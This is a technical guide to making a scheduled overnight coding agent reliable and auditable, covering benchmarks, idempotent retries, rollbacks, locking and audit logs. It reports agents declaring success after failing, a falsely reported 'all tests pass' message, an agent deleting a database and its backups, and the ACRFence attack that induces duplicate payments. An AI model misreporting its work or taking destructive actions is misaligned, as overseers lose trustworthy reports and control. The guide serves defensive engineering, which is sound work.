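The disagreement is partly about what counts as consistent. Rabanser and colleagues score each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs, so an agent that always fails gets the full score of 1. If a better model then lets it succeed in four of five runs, its score drops to 0.36, while its pass^k rises. Their score measures how predictable the outcome is, which matters when a team decides what to delegate. For the 2 a.m. run, pass^k is more relevant, because the team gains nothing from an agent that fails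 every night.

Measured by pass^k, the newest models are clearly more consistent than those of early 2026, at least on Toolathlon. The evidence that they have become more predictable is weaker, and Rabanser and colleagues did not test Opus 5. They also found that models have not become reliably better at telling their own successes from their failures, so a team can't rely on the agent to flag its failed runs.

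Agents score lower on harder tests. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek et al., 2026) extends *τ-bench* with 97 banking tasks in which agents have to find the rules, and some of the tools, in about 700 documents. The tasks require 9.5 tool calls on average, slightly fewer than the 2 a.m. run. GPT-5.2 had the highest single-attempt success rate, at 25.5%, and no model succeeded in all four of four attempts on more than 13.4% of tasks. Search was only part of the problem, since the best model reached just 39.7% when it was given the necessary documents. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, later put the remaining room for improvement at about 63 percentage points, which implies a best score of about 37%.

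These banking agents also have to work with a simulated customer. In *τ²-Bench* (2025), an earlier successor to *τ-bench*, success fell by around 20% when agents had to guide a user instead of controlling all the tools themselves. The 2 a.m. agent has no user to guide, so the banking scores may underestimate its success rate.

### From a benchmark to the nightly run

Opus 5 passes 85.8% of tasks on MCP Atlas but 26.0% on *AutomationBench*. MCP Atlas tasks need three to six calls, and a model passes a task if its answer covers at least 75% of the expected facts. *AutomationBench* requires every record to be correct, and its designers added misleading entries and conflicting rules until current models failed. On a separate set of simple tasks with explicit instructions, even the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 97%.

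Updating a known ticket or posting a message is closer to these simple tasks than choosing the right bug among similar reports. Even if every nightly run had a 97% chance of success, the chance of a month without a failure would be only 40%.

A team can make an agent's task easier by offering it fewer tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on *AutomationBench* rose from 9.6% to 14.3% when it had ready-made tools for only the actions the task required. The gain is modest, but offering fewer tools also improves security.

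#### What the tests omit about real services

Benchmarks need repeatable conditions, so their designers remove many of the failures that affect a real service over time:

- **Expired logins.** *AutomationBench* does not simulate authentication. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) started with 5,588 server configurations and filtered out those that needed keys, which left 70 servers.
- **Leftovers from earlier runs.** *SaaS-Bench* (2026) uses 23 real applications on local machines and restores each to a prepared state before every task. The 2 a.m. agent finds whatever it left behind the night before.
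- **Changing data and interfaces.** For Toolathlon, Anthropic pinned the financial data and the software images to fixed versions. The records in *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of customer management tasks, are synthetic, and it involves no live vendor system.
- **Temporary errors.** Scale AI added automatic retries for these in April 2026, which makes the comparison between models fairer but hides how often the errors occur.

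*MCPMark* tested models on the official remote interfaces of GitHub and Notion, where most succeeded in fewer than 25% of attempts. GPT-5 with medium effort reached 47.8% on GitHub tasks, compared with 76.2% on tasks using a local database. Wu and colleagues suspect this gap exists because models have had less training on remote services, so it isn't necessarily due to outages or rate limits.

Rabanser and colleagues injected interface, authentication and tool errors with a probability of 20%. Most models performed almost as well as they did without the errors, and changes to field names and data formats also did little harm. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning hurt many models more. The team can keep its saved prompt fixed, but the wording of tickets will vary because different customers and colleagues write them. The agent could also see the injected errors, so these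 results don't cover failures that look like successes, which an agent cannot recover from.

Opus 4.8 scores 76.2% on the public Toolathlon leaderboard, compared with 79.9% in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic attributes the gap to 11 of 324 runs in which the benchmark's harness produced no record of any work. Excluding those runs is reasonable when comparing models, but a nightly job that failed at the same rate would miss about one run a month.

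A team can get a more relevant figure by testing its own workflow in separate Linear and Slack workspaces. It could give the agent the same ticket ten times, check the state of each service after every run, and repeat the test with an expired token and with more tickets than fit in one response. Nightly production runs add evidence slowly. After 30 clean runs in a row, the Wilson interval used earlier for the injection tests still includes a true failure rate of up to 11.4%, which is also the failure rate of a 12-call run when each call succeeds 99% of the time.

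## Retries, duplicate actions and half-finished work

Suppose the 2 a.m. agent posts its summary to Slack and the call times out. The request may never have reached Slack, or Slack may have posted the message and the reply was lost. The agent can't tell which from the timeout, so retrying may post the summary twice, and not retrying may leave the team without it.

An error message can be equally ambiguous. According to Slack's *chat.postMessage method*, part of an operation may have succeeded before the service returned `internal_error` or `fatal_error`. A rate-limit error, by contrast, means Slack refused the request, so the agent can safely retry after the time Slack specifies.

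### What a retry costs

Suppose a pipeline makes 1,000 writes, 20 of them time out, and 10 of those 20 had taken effect.

| Response to the 20 timeouts | Duplicate writes | Missing writes |
|---|---|---|
| Retry all of them | 10 | 0 |
| Retry none of them | 0 | 10 |
| Retry all of them with idempotency keys | 0 | 0 |

The 2 a.m. run makes five writes to outside services (a branch, a pull request, a ticket status, a comment and a Slack message), so 1,000 writes take 200 nights. At these rates, the team would see a duplicate or missing write about once every 20 nights.

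An idempotency key is an identifier that the caller sends with a request. The service stores the key with the result, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the stored result instead of repeating the action. The zeros in the table depend on the service doing this and on every retry eventually getting through. If two of the 20 retries never get through, one write will be missing on average.

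Some writes don't need an idempotency key. Setting a ticket's status to "in review" twice has the same result as setting it once, but adding a comment twice leaves two comments.

Many client libraries retry automatically after a timeout, without telling the model. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) measured the effect on six simulated services by comparing each run with a record of what the services had done. Across four models, hidden retries reduced the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. Teams should switch off automatic retries for any write that has no idempotency key.

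### Why the harness should assign the key

A conventional program can retry by resending the same request, but an agent may write a new one. For example, "Fixed the rounding error in invoices" might become "Invoice rounding bug fixed" on the second attempt.

Keys that depend on a request's content fail when the model rewords the message on a retry, because the key changes and the service accepts both versions. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes its key from the agent, the type of action, the content and the time period. This works if code resends a saved request within the same period.

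A content key can also block a write that the task needs. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) replayed recorded runs in which an agent's code had failed after some of its writes had taken effect. In 14 to 18 of 30 harmful recoveries, a content key would have matched every harmful write. But it would also have matched required writes in 30 runs, for example when the agent had emptied a shopping cart and needed to add the same product again.

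The evidence on letting the model choose the key is mixed. In a pilot with 17 cases and one small model, Trofimov and Novikov found that model-supplied keys reduced harmful recoveries only from six cases to five, because the model gave the same operation a new key. Li's models usually kept the same key. When the original request was delayed, agents reused its key in 432 retries, none of which caused a duplicate, and changed it in two. The more common mistake was to send the first attempt without a key. This happened before 56 retries, 68% of which caused duplicates. The tasks also differed, since Li's agents repeated a single call while Trofimov and Novikov's rewrote a whole block of code.

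It is safer for the harness to build the key from the run and the intended step, such as `2026-10-07/slack-summary`. The 2 a.m. run may open one pull request, change one status, add one comment and post one message, so the harness can name these steps before the model starts. It should save the exact request with the key. The payment company Stripe, whose rules Li's simulated billing service follows, rejects a reused key if the request details have changed, so a reworded request would fail.

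Detecting duplicates is harder if the number of writes isn't fixed. When an agent may post several comments, the harness can't distinguish a second comment from a reworded copy of the first. The team can have the agent list all its writes before making any, so the harness can number them.

### Searching before writing again

Slack's documented arguments for posting a message don't include an idempotency key. The caller can instead attach metadata identifying the run and step, and search the channel for it before retrying. Anyone in the workspace can access this metadata, so it must not contain secrets. The search needs permission to read the channel's history, and giving the agent that permission would restore its access to one of the private stores the company had removed. The separate job that posts the message should do the search, so the agent never sees the results.

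GitHub makes duplicate pull requests easier to avoid, because it does not allow two open ones between the same pair of branches. If the harness always uses the same branch name for a given run and ticket, a retry fails instead of creating a duplicate.

However, an agent can search too early. Suppose a request times out but is only delayed, and takes effect an hour later. Until then, every search gives the same result as if the request had been lost, so an agent that reliably resends lost requests within the hour will also resend this one and create a duplicate. Li proves that no amount of searching avoids this unless the agent knows the longest possible delay.

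Six leading models created duplicates in only 0.5% of runs when the service had acted and only the reply was missing, but in 56% when the original request was still on its way. Software that waited two minutes before searching achieved 99% exactly-once success when the delay was always 90 seconds, but waiting an hour achieved only 84% when the delay varied from 40 seconds to two hours.

Li concludes that waiting is a poor substitute for keys. That is true when a customer needs an answer, but at 2 a.m. an hour's delay hardly matters. If the run finishes its writes by 4 a.m., a second job at 6 a.m. would catch even the two-hour delays in Li's test, and the team would still have its summary before work.

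Leading models created fewer duplicates when they could not search (13%) than when they could search up-to-date records (28%). Without a search, they usually asked a human operator instead of trusting a result that was still incomplete. No operator is available to answer overnight, but in a separate test, duplicates did not increase when the operator never replied. The harness should therefore let the agent record a write as "unknown" and leave it for someone to check in the morning.

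### When only some of the services change

A database transaction makes several changes take effect together or not at all, but no transaction spans GitHub, Linear and Slack. If the 2 a.m. run opens its pull request but fails to update the ticket, and the agent then posts in Slack that everything worked, the team will believe the ticket is up to date. The next night's run will find the ticket still open and may fix the same bug again.

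The usual remedy is the saga pattern. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes it as a series of smaller transactions, each with a compensating action that can undo its effects. In the end, either every step succeeds or the program rolls all of them back, as *Accompanist* (2026) puts the guarantee. For the nightly run, the compensating actions would be:

| Step | Compensating action | What it cannot undo |
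|---|---|---|
| Push a branch | Delete the branch | Copies that other people have made |
| Open a pull request | Close it | Notifications, and anything readers of a public repository have seen |
| Change the ticket's status | Restore the old status, if nobody has changed it since | Automations that reacted to the change |
| Comment on the ticket | Delete or correct the comment | Notifications |
| Post to Slack | Edit or delete the message | What people have already read |

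Steps that cannot be undone, such as sending the Slack message, should come last, after the others have succeeded. Opening a public pull request is also irreversible, but it can't come last because the ticket and the message link to it. For public code, the company therefore needs an approval or a staged write before the agent opens the pull request.

Rolling back is often the wrong choice for this run. If Linear is down, it is better to update the ticket later than to close a good pull request and lose the night's work. The company should use the compensating actions only for runs that should not have acted at all, such as one that fixed the wrong ticket.

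The agent should not improvise a rollback. In three of the harmful recoveries that Trofimov and Novikov examined, the agent emptied a shopping cart whose contents predated the run. Even *RAC* criticises an earlier framework, *SagaLLM* (2025), for relying on a language model to find the inputs for compensating calls. A program can instead save the pull request number and the ticket's old status as the run proceeds. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that undoing one agent's work can require coordination with other agents if their actions are interleaved. Compensating actions can also time out, so they need the same protection against repeats as the original writes.

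### Repeated events and overlapping runs

A service can also start the agent twice for one event. If the company extends the example so that a new Linear ticket or Slack message starts a run, the service reports the event by sending a webhook, which is an HTTP request, to the company's server. If the server doesn't reply in time, the service may send the webhook again. There is no common standard for these retries, according to *Event Delivery Semantics* (2026), which proposes one. Slack, Linear and GitHub behave differently. The table draws on Slack's *The Events API*, Linear's *Webhooks* and three GitHub guides, *Redelivering webhooks*, *Best practices for using webhooks* and *About webhook delivery failures*.

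| Service | Time to reply | Automatic retries | Identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 30 seconds on Enterprise Server, its self-hosted version | None, but an administrator or a script can resend events for three days | `X-GitHub-Delivery`, which stays the same when GitHub resends an event |
| Slack | 3 seconds | Almost at once, after 1 minute and after 5 minutes, then hourly for 24 hours if the team turns this on | `event_id` |
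| Linear | 5 seconds | After 1 minute, 1 hour and 6 hours | `Linear-Delivery` |

An agent run takes far longer than any of these limits. A server that waits for the agent to finish before replying to Slack could start four runs for one message, one for the original delivery and three for the retries. The server should put the event in a queue, reply immediately and let another process start the agent.

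The server also has to record which events it has received. If it saves an event's identifier first and crashes before queuing the work, it will ignore the retry and lose the event. If it queues the work first and crashes before saving the identifier, the retry will start a second run. Saving the identifier and the queued work in one database transaction prevents both problems. The server should keep identifiers for at least three days, because someone may resend a GitHub event that late. Lost events are the greater risk with GitHub, which recommends a scheduled script that finds failed deliveries and resends them.

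Two runs can also overlap without a repeated event. A developer might start the bug-fix run by hand at 1:55 a.m., and five minutes later the scheduled run picks up the same ticket. Idempotency keys do not help here, because each run has its own keys.

A lock prevents two runs from working on the same ticket at once. Changing the ticket's status to "in progress" is not a reliable lock, because both runs may read the old status before either changes it. In GitHub Actions, a `concurrency` group keeps two runs of the same workflow from executing together, but it doesn't cover an agent on a vendor's machine or a developer's laptop. For those, the company needs a shared record that only one run can claim.

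The lock needs an expiry time, or a crashed run would block the ticket forever. But if the lock lasts 30 minutes and the agent spends 35 waiting for a rate limit, another run may start while the original is still working. To prevent conflicting writes, the lock can give each run a higher number than the last, and the job that applies the writes can reject any run whose number is out of date. An outdated write can still get through if a newer run starts in the short gap between that check and the write, because Linear and Slack don't check the number.

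### Resuming after a crash

If a CI runner fails partway through a job, its replacement needs a record of what the agent has already done. Restoring the agent's saved conversation is not enough, because it may predate the agent's last action. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this gap. An agent makes a bank transfer, and then a service controlled by the payee sends a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The framework restores the agent to a point before the transfer, and the agent tries again with a new transaction number, so the bank pays twice. The paper also lists reports of repeated tool calls in several agent products, including LangGraph, where tools ran again when a run resumed.

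The harness should therefore record the key and the exact request before sending each write, and the result afterwards. When it resumes, it can skip any step that has a recorded result. A request without one may or may not have reached the service, so the harness treats it like a timeout and either repeats it with the same key or first searches the service to see whether it went through. This log is not enough if the service offers neither keys nor a search. *Agent libOS* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier systems that a local log cannot protect outside effects by itself.

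The log and any unpushed code must be stored away from the runner, because a new GitHub-hosted run starts on a fresh machine. If the agent has finished the fix but not pushed it, a copy of the change saves an hour's work and prevents a second attempt from producing a different patch under the same key.

### Model-led or coded recovery

The best argument for letting the model recover by itself is that it can handle situations nobody planned for. It can read an unfamiliar error message, notice that half a batch went through and send only the rest. When told to act exactly once, the leading models Li tested almost always searched before retrying, and they did much better than code that blindly repeated every timed-out request.

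Software safeguards against duplicate actions did not always help agents. Li tested a software layer that adds idempotency keys where the service accepts them, searches before an identical retry and blocks repeats it can't verify. With the services' original interfaces, where few writes accepted a key, Claude Opus 5.5 acted exactly once in 77% of runs with or without the layer. For GPT-6 Sol, duplicates from delayed requests rose from 50% to 71% with the layer. The layer had sent the model a message that it would check before any retry, so the model consulted the operator less often and relied on a check that couldn't detect delayed requests.

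But the model's judgement depends on details that should not matter. When Li removed one sentence asking for every action to happen exactly once, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% in cases that a search could have resolved. In *RetryBench* (2026), two GPT models retried less often when "retry" was the first option in the list. In 90% of Li's runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as complete, so the team can't rely on agents to report duplicates.

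Li simulated network faults, whereas Trofimov and Novikov studied failures that arose naturally from errors in the agents' own code. They estimate that 24.6% of recoveries after a partly completed block did harm (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%). Two thirds of the harmful recoveries in their sample duplicated something. Most of the data comes from a simulated shopping application and from older or smaller models, so the rate could be quite different for a current model fixing bugs.

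Coded recovery works best when the services support it. In Li's tests, adding keys to every write reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%, and with the software layer as well, 99% of runs acted exactly once. Code also behaves the same way every night, and a team can test it by cutting the connection after each step. But code can't correct a bad decision. A third of the harmful recoveries in Trofimov and Novikov's sample deleted something or made a wrong new write, such as ordering the wrong product, and a key would not have prevented most of these.

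For the 2 a.m. run, code should control the idempotency keys, the order of writes, the retries and any rollback, because the company knows these steps in advance. The model should write the fix and the text, and can help diagnose an unfamiliar error. If neither an idempotency key nor a search can show whether a write took effect, a person should resolve the question.

### The 2 a.m. run in a safe order

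The agent does its work in step 2, and ordinary code carries out the rest.

| Step | Protection against repeats | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Lock the ticket and save its number and status | Only one run can hold the lock | The ticket is still open and has no open pull request |
| 2. Fix the bug and run the tests | Nothing outside the runner has changed, so the agent can start again | The tests pass, and a copy of the change exists outside the runner |
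| 3. Push the branch | The branch name comes from the run and the ticket | The latest commit matches the saved change |
| 4. Open the draft pull request | Search for one from this branch first | Exactly one exists, in the right repository |
| 5. Set the ticket to "in review" | Repeating the change has no further effect, but code first checks that nobody else has changed the status | The right ticket has the new status |
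| 6. Comment with a link to the pull request | Search the ticket for the run's identifier first | Exactly one comment contains it |
| 7. Post the summary to Slack | Search for the run's metadata first | Exactly one message has it |
| 8. Mark the run as finished and release the lock | The saved log shows which steps are complete | Every step has a result or an entry marked "unknown" |

The program in step 7 should write the summary from the saved results, not from the agent's description of what it did. If Linear is down at step 5, the run can skip to step 7 and post "Pull request open, ticket not updated". The 6 a.m. job then retries steps 5 and 6, and if they succeed, it edits the Slack message. Slack keeps the message's metadata unless the edit replaces it, so a later search will still find the message. If Linear is still down at 6 a.m., the job alerts the person responsible for the run,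 who can update the ticket by hand.

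## What an audit trail must show and what the rules require

A developer who finds a mistaken change or message after an overnight run can start with the log used to resume interrupted runs, which records each write and its result. That log doesn't show what the agent had read, which version of its instructions it followed or who had allowed the action. An audit trail links this information to the writes and their results, so that someone who wasn't watching the run can work out what happened and under whose authority.

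### Six questions about a run

| Question | Record for the 2 a.m. run | What teams easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what started it? | The schedule, event or API call, and the person who set it up | An earlier trigger, such as a stranger's issue that made a bot post a command |
| Which versions ran? | The commit of the workflow and instruction files, the saved prompt, the exact model, the harness version and the list of tools | A hosted prompt that someone edited outside Git |
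| What did it read? | Tickets, error reports, files and web pages, as they were at the time | A ticket that its author has edited since |
| Which calls did it make, and as whom? | Each call with its arguments, its result and the account it used | Calls that failed or that the harness refused |
| What changed? | The commit, the pull request, the ticket's old and new status, the comment and the message | Changes made through shell commands |
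| Who approved it? | The person, rule or classifier that allowed each step, and the person who approved the merge | Commits added after the approval |

Earlier versions of a prompt are hardest to recover when a vendor stores it. According to Cursor's *Compliance and Monitoring*, the company's audit log records who changed a shared automation and which fields they changed, but never the text of a prompt. The team would know that a colleague edited the prompt, but not what it said before. Cursor also lets teams manage automations through Terraform, a tool that reads configuration from files, which the team can keep in Git.

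An approval record should show who or what approved the action. Anthropic treats the saved prompt of a scheduled task as an assignment, not as consent to particular actions during the run. In runs on its cloud, a classifier normally decides whether to allow an action that would otherwise need approval, but after repeated blocks the run stops and waits for a person. "Approved" could therefore mean that either a colleague or a model reviewed the action. According to *OpenTelemetry Export*, Cursor can record whether a person, an automatic review or a script allowed a call in its separate Grok Bot product, or whether the call went through unchecked. Teams could usefully add this field to their own agents' logs.

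### Why the agent's summary is not evidence

A log lists events from one component, such as the CI platform or the firewall. A trace uses a shared identifier to connect the operations in one task across several components. Developers use traces mainly to find faults and slow steps, and often keep only a sample of them. An audit trail must be a complete record of the actions it covers, and the people and programs it describes must not be able to change it.

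The agent's account of its work is text the model generates from the conversation. It can be wrong for the same reason the work is wrong, for example if the model misread a result. The models tested on *AutomationBench* usually declared success even when they had failed. An outsider who controls the agent through an injected instruction can also influence its summary. Asking the agent afterwards why it did something doesn't solve this, because the model can produce a plausible reason whether or not that reason affected the action.

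The summary still helps an investigator decide where to look. Anthropic lets a user ask Claude why a scheduled task did nothing last night. Claude reads the run's log to answer, which is better than relying on the agent's memory, but the answer is still a model's interpretation, so the user should check it against the log.

A status label is not reliable evidence that an agent completed its task. In Anthropic's product, a run is labeled "Succeeded" if the session ended without a reported failure, even if a blocked network request kept the agent from doing the work. If the user later archives the session, the label changes to "Cancelled".

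### Reconstructing a wrong Slack post

Suppose the 2 a.m. agent still writes its own Slack summary, and on 7 October it posts "BUG-428 fixed, all tests pass". In the morning, a developer sees that the tests on the pull request failed. The company runs the agent in its own CI, with a logging proxy in front of the model and a gateway in front of the connectors. Every record contains the run number, 7731.

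| Time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00:07 | CI log | The schedule started run 7731, with the commit and the versions of the model and harness |
| 02:01:15 | Connector log | The agent read BUG-428 in Linear under its own identity |
| 02:18:30 | Harness log | The agent ran the tests but kept only the first 100 lines of output, and the command returned success |
| 02:18:32 | Model-proxy log | The model received those 100 lines, none of which mentions a failure |
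| 02:24:10 | GitHub audit log | The agent's app opened pull request 913 |
| 02:26:02 | Connector log | The agent called Slack with the text "BUG-428 fixed, all tests pass" |
| 02:26:03 | Slack | The message appeared in the team's channel, with the run number in its metadata |
| 02:33:41 | CI log | 3 of 212 tests failed on pull request 913 |

The investigator uses Slack's record to trace the message back to run 7731. The connector log has the same text, so nobody changed the message on the way. The model-proxy log holds the ticket and the error report as the model received them. If neither contains an instruction to claim success, prompt injection is an unlikely cause.

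The harness log shows why the mistake happened. The agent had run `npm test | head -100`, which returned only the first 100 lines of output, and the failures were not among them. When commands are joined by a pipe, the shell by default reports the exit status of the last one. The `head` command succeeded, so the shell reported success although the tests had failed.

The remedy for this cause is to have a conventional job run the tests and supply the result for the message. Without the contents of the model-proxy log, the team would know only that the message was wrong, not whether the model had ignored a reported failure or had never received one. The team might then switch to another model that makes the same mistake.

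The records contain everything the model received, but they don't show why it shortened the output. Replaying the request can't show why either, because the model may produce a different command.

### Where the chain breaks

The reconstruction depends on the shared run number. Suppose a developer had started another run by hand at 1:55 a.m., both runs used the same bot account, and both posted to Slack at about 2:26. Without a run number in the messages, the investigator would have to match each message to a run by time. If the runner's clock was 30 seconds off, the closest match could be the wrong run. Comparing the message text as well would help only if the two messages differed.

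Each service stores with each change the identifier that prevents duplicate writes, so these identifiers can also link the records if they include the run number.

Inside the company's own systems, a trace identifier can automatically link an agent's log records to the program that started it. When a program starts Claude Code within a trace through Anthropic's software development kit, it passes on the trace's identifier, and the agent's log records then include it. Anthropic's tracing is still in beta. Cursor's exported logs have no trace identifiers, but all of an agent's records share a conversation identifier. A program that starts a Cursor automation through a webhook receives this identifier in the reply and should save it with its own run number.

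Using an employee's accounts leaves another gap in the audit trail. Suppose the run is a hosted task that belongs to a developer named Mara. GitHub then shows Mara as the author of the pull request, and Linear shows that she changed the ticket. If she was on call that night and also working on tickets, the services' records may not separate her actions from the agent's. Two of her scheduled tasks would be equally hard to tell apart. The vendor's transcript can fill the gap, but the run is a session in Mara's own account, so she can delete evidence that could clear her of a mistake or show that she made one.

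GitHub avoids part of this problem for agents it recognises. According to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*, each agent event has a field marking the actor as an agent, the identifier of the agent's session if there was one, and the name of the person who initiated it. But an agent that uses an employee's token from an ordinary script may appear only as that employee.

### What GitHub, Anthropic and Cursor record

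| | GitHub | Anthropic | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main audit log** | Agents' actions, with session and user | Administrative and resource events, such as sign-ins and new projects | Changes to settings, members, keys and shared automations |
| **Prompts and tool calls** | Streaming in public preview for some enterprises | Transcripts of some sessions, and optional telemetry | Optional export |
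| **Size limit** | 1 MB for each streamed record | 10,000 bytes for each tool input or text result in a transcript, by default | 8 KiB for each side of a tool call |
| **Period covered** | 180 days of agent activity | 180 days in the exported audit log, six years in the Activity Feed | From the moment the team turns on the export |
| **Important gap** | The documented streaming fields don't include the session identifier | The Compliance API has no transcripts of scheduled Claude Code tasks | The audit log leaves out automation runs |

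The table compares the companies' own documentation, and many of these features require an enterprise plan. GitHub has the most direct record of what an agent did on its platform. Its audit log view also covers agents from other vendors, according to GitHub's *Enterprise AI Controls & agent control plane now generally available* (2026). GitHub's separate list of agent sessions goes back only 24 hours, according to *Monitoring agentic activity in your enterprise*, so by Monday morning it no longer shows Friday night's run.

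GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) announced the addition of prompts, responses and tool calls. GitHub truncates any record over 1 MB. At roughly four bytes per token, a request reaches that size at about 250,000 tokens, so truncation would affect the longest runs, which are also the hardest to understand without a record.

Agentic Workflows produces a fuller record. GitHub logs network destinations at the firewall, requests at the model proxy and tool calls at the MCP gateway. All three sit outside the agent's container, so a misled agent can't easily avoid leaving a record there. GitHub also logs access to environment variables, but from inside the container. The model proxy logs metadata about requests and responses, which might not have been enough to find the shortened test output.

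Anthropic's transcript coverage has a gap that would affect the 2 a.m. run. Its Compliance API gives enterprise customers transcripts of many sessions and an Activity Feed of events. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*, the transcripts leave out Claude Code sessions that run in Anthropic's cloud, including scheduled tasks, and sessions authenticated with a Claude Console API key. Teams usually run Claude Code at night in one of these two ways. The transcripts do include scheduled tasks in Cowork, Anthropic's product for general office work, so it is possible to cover unattended runs.

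According to Anthropic, the Activity Feed still records related events, such as when a Claude Code agent is created or deleted, or when an identity token is exchanged for short-lived cloud credentials. Anthropic's *Access audit logs* describes an older export that includes events such as sign-ins and new conversations but not the contents of chats.

When Claude Code runs in a team's own CI, it can send telemetry to a collector the team operates. Anthropic's *Monitoring* explains that telemetry is off by default, and that prompts, responses and tool details each need a further setting. Administrators can fix the destination so that a developer's settings can't redirect the data. A team that turns on only the main setting gets token counts and a list of events but not the commands, and may not notice until after an incident.

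Cursor's administrative audit log can show how many secrets a run loaded, but not which ones. Its separate activity export can include the arguments and results of every finished tool call, but only after an administrator has turned on three settings. Records of runs under a service account don't identify a user, so the team has to keep its own list of who owns each automation.

No vendor can retrieve content that wasn't recorded at the time. Cursor's export does not include runs from before it was turned on, and Anthropic's Activity Feed has, with a few exceptions, nothing from periods when the Compliance API was off. Anthropic does record who turned the API off. Before relying on any of these products, a team should therefore cause a harmless failure in a test run and try to reconstruct it.

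#### A common format for agent records

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for logs, metrics and traces. Its semantic conventions set field names, so a team can search records from several vendors in the same way. They cover model calls, agent runs and, since version 1.39, calls through MCP.

These names are still changing. Greptime (2026) lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including one that replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. A saved search for the old name would miss newer records without reporting an error. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has the status "Development". According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, and that repository had no official release by 21 August.

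The conventions are worth using because private names would make the records even harder to combine. The team should store the version of the conventions with each record and test its searches after every upgrade. Records in a common format can still be incomplete or duplicated. Cursor's exported measurements can have gaps after a delivery failure, and its logs can arrive twice, so neither gives a reliable count of actions without further processing.

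### Protecting the records

The agent in the PocketOS case used one token to delete a database and its backups. An audit trail in the same account could have been deleted too. Audit records should therefore be in an account that none of the agent's credentials can change, and the components that write the records should have permission to add entries but not to edit or delete them. Some storage services offer a lock that prevents even administrators from deleting a record before a set date.

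A hash chain makes later changes visible. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data, and each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the new entry and H is the hash function. If someone alters entry 5, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. An attacker who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the company should regularly save the latest hash somewhere else. The chain can't reveal an action that no component recorded or an entry that was false when it was written.

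Anthropic's *Access Transparency* offers this kind of protection for a narrower purpose. It records when Anthropic's employees access a customer's content, but does not cover what the customer's agents do. A beta feature adds the access events to a signed, append-only log that the customer can verify independently.

#### Retention

The right retention period depends on how long problems take to appear. At Cline, 58 days passed between the launch of the vulnerable workflow and the unauthorised release. If the company had kept records for only 30 days, it would have lost those from the first four weeks.

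Audits need records from longer periods than GitHub's 180-day view covers. If an auditor examines controls over the whole of 2026, the view on 31 December goes back only to 4 July, so the company has to export the earlier events while they are still available.

#### Secrets and personal data in logs

An audit trail of an agent's work collects text from many places, including error reports with customers' details and command output with credentials. Anyone who can read the trail can read all of this, even without access to the original accounts. On a public repository, the CI logs are public. An attacker can also use such records to extract secrets, as Meged did with Claude Code's job summary.

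Cursor removes recognisable secrets, email addresses and US social security numbers from the content it exports, but it warns that patterns can't catch everything. For example, a password in a field with an unusual name may pass through. Cursor advises teams to log metadata such as the user, time and file instead of the content where possible.

Logs can also contain injected instructions. If a company asks an agent to explain a failure, the agent reads whatever a stranger put in the ticket or error report. That agent should have no write permissions and no access to other private data.

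Append-only storage makes it harder to delete personal data when the company no longer has a reason to keep it. The company can keep the content in a separate encrypted store and put only a reference and a hash in the permanent log. It can then delete the content, or its encryption key, without breaking the log's hash chain. The hash should use a secret key, because someone could otherwise hash a list of likely email addresses and look for a match.

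### SOC 2 and ISO 27001

In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant assesses a service company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often a year. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and a certification body can confirm that a company meets it. Both are generally voluntary, but customers often require one by contract.

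| Subject | SOC 2 criteria | ISO/IEC 27001:2022, Annex A | Evidence for the 2 a.m. run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | CC6.1 to CC6.3: restrict access, authorise it, and change or remove it when roles change | 5.15 to 5.18 and 8.2: access rules, identities, authentication, access rights and privileged access | The agent's accounts, scopes and owner, and the date of the last review |
| Logging | CC7.2 and CC7.3: monitor for anomalies and evaluate security events | 8.15 to 8.17: keep and protect logs, monitor systems and synchronise clocks | Linked run records, and proof that someone responds to alerts |
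| Change control | CC8.1: authorise, document, test, approve and implement changes | 8.32: manage changes to systems | The ticket, the pull request, the test results and the approval |

Neither standard has a special rule for LLM agents or sets a log retention period. The company defines its own controls, and the auditor tests whether it follows them. ISO 27001 also lets a company leave out a control in Annex A if it justifies the omission.

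In a Type II audit, the accountant might select 25 merged changes from the year and ask for the approval and test results for each. A CI record linked to the exact commit would be strong evidence that the tests passed, unlike the agent's own statement. Editing the agent's prompt or connectors can change its behaviour as much as editing its code, so the company should put those edits through change control too.

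### When one agent writes code and another approves it

Separation of duties means that no one can both make a change and approve it. SOC 2's criterion CC6.3 and ISO 27001's control 5.3 refer to it. It protects against fraud as well as mistakes, because someone who wants to add a back door has to persuade or deceive a colleague.

A person who can edit the prompts of both the coding agent and the reviewing agent can have one write a change and the other approve it. GitHub's rule against approving one's own pull request would not prevent this if the agents use separate accounts. The same applies to an outsider whose text reaches both agents.

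Like the model that screens staged writes, a reviewing agent can miss a flaw because it is the same kind of model as the author or because a convincing description misleads it.

A reviewing agent examines every line at any hour, while a tired developer may approve a long change without reading it. That is a good reason to have an agent review the code as well as a person. It doesn't justify removing the person, because the agent can't be held accountable and whoever controls its configuration controls its decision.

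CC8.1 requires approval of changes but doesn't require every approver to be human. But if the company's policy says that a second developer reviews each change, an agent's approval breaks that policy, and an auditor can report it as an exception. A company that wants automatic approval should define the permitted cases in its policy and enforce them with ordinary code, for example by allowing only changes to the documentation folder. That folder must not contain instruction files that other agents load.

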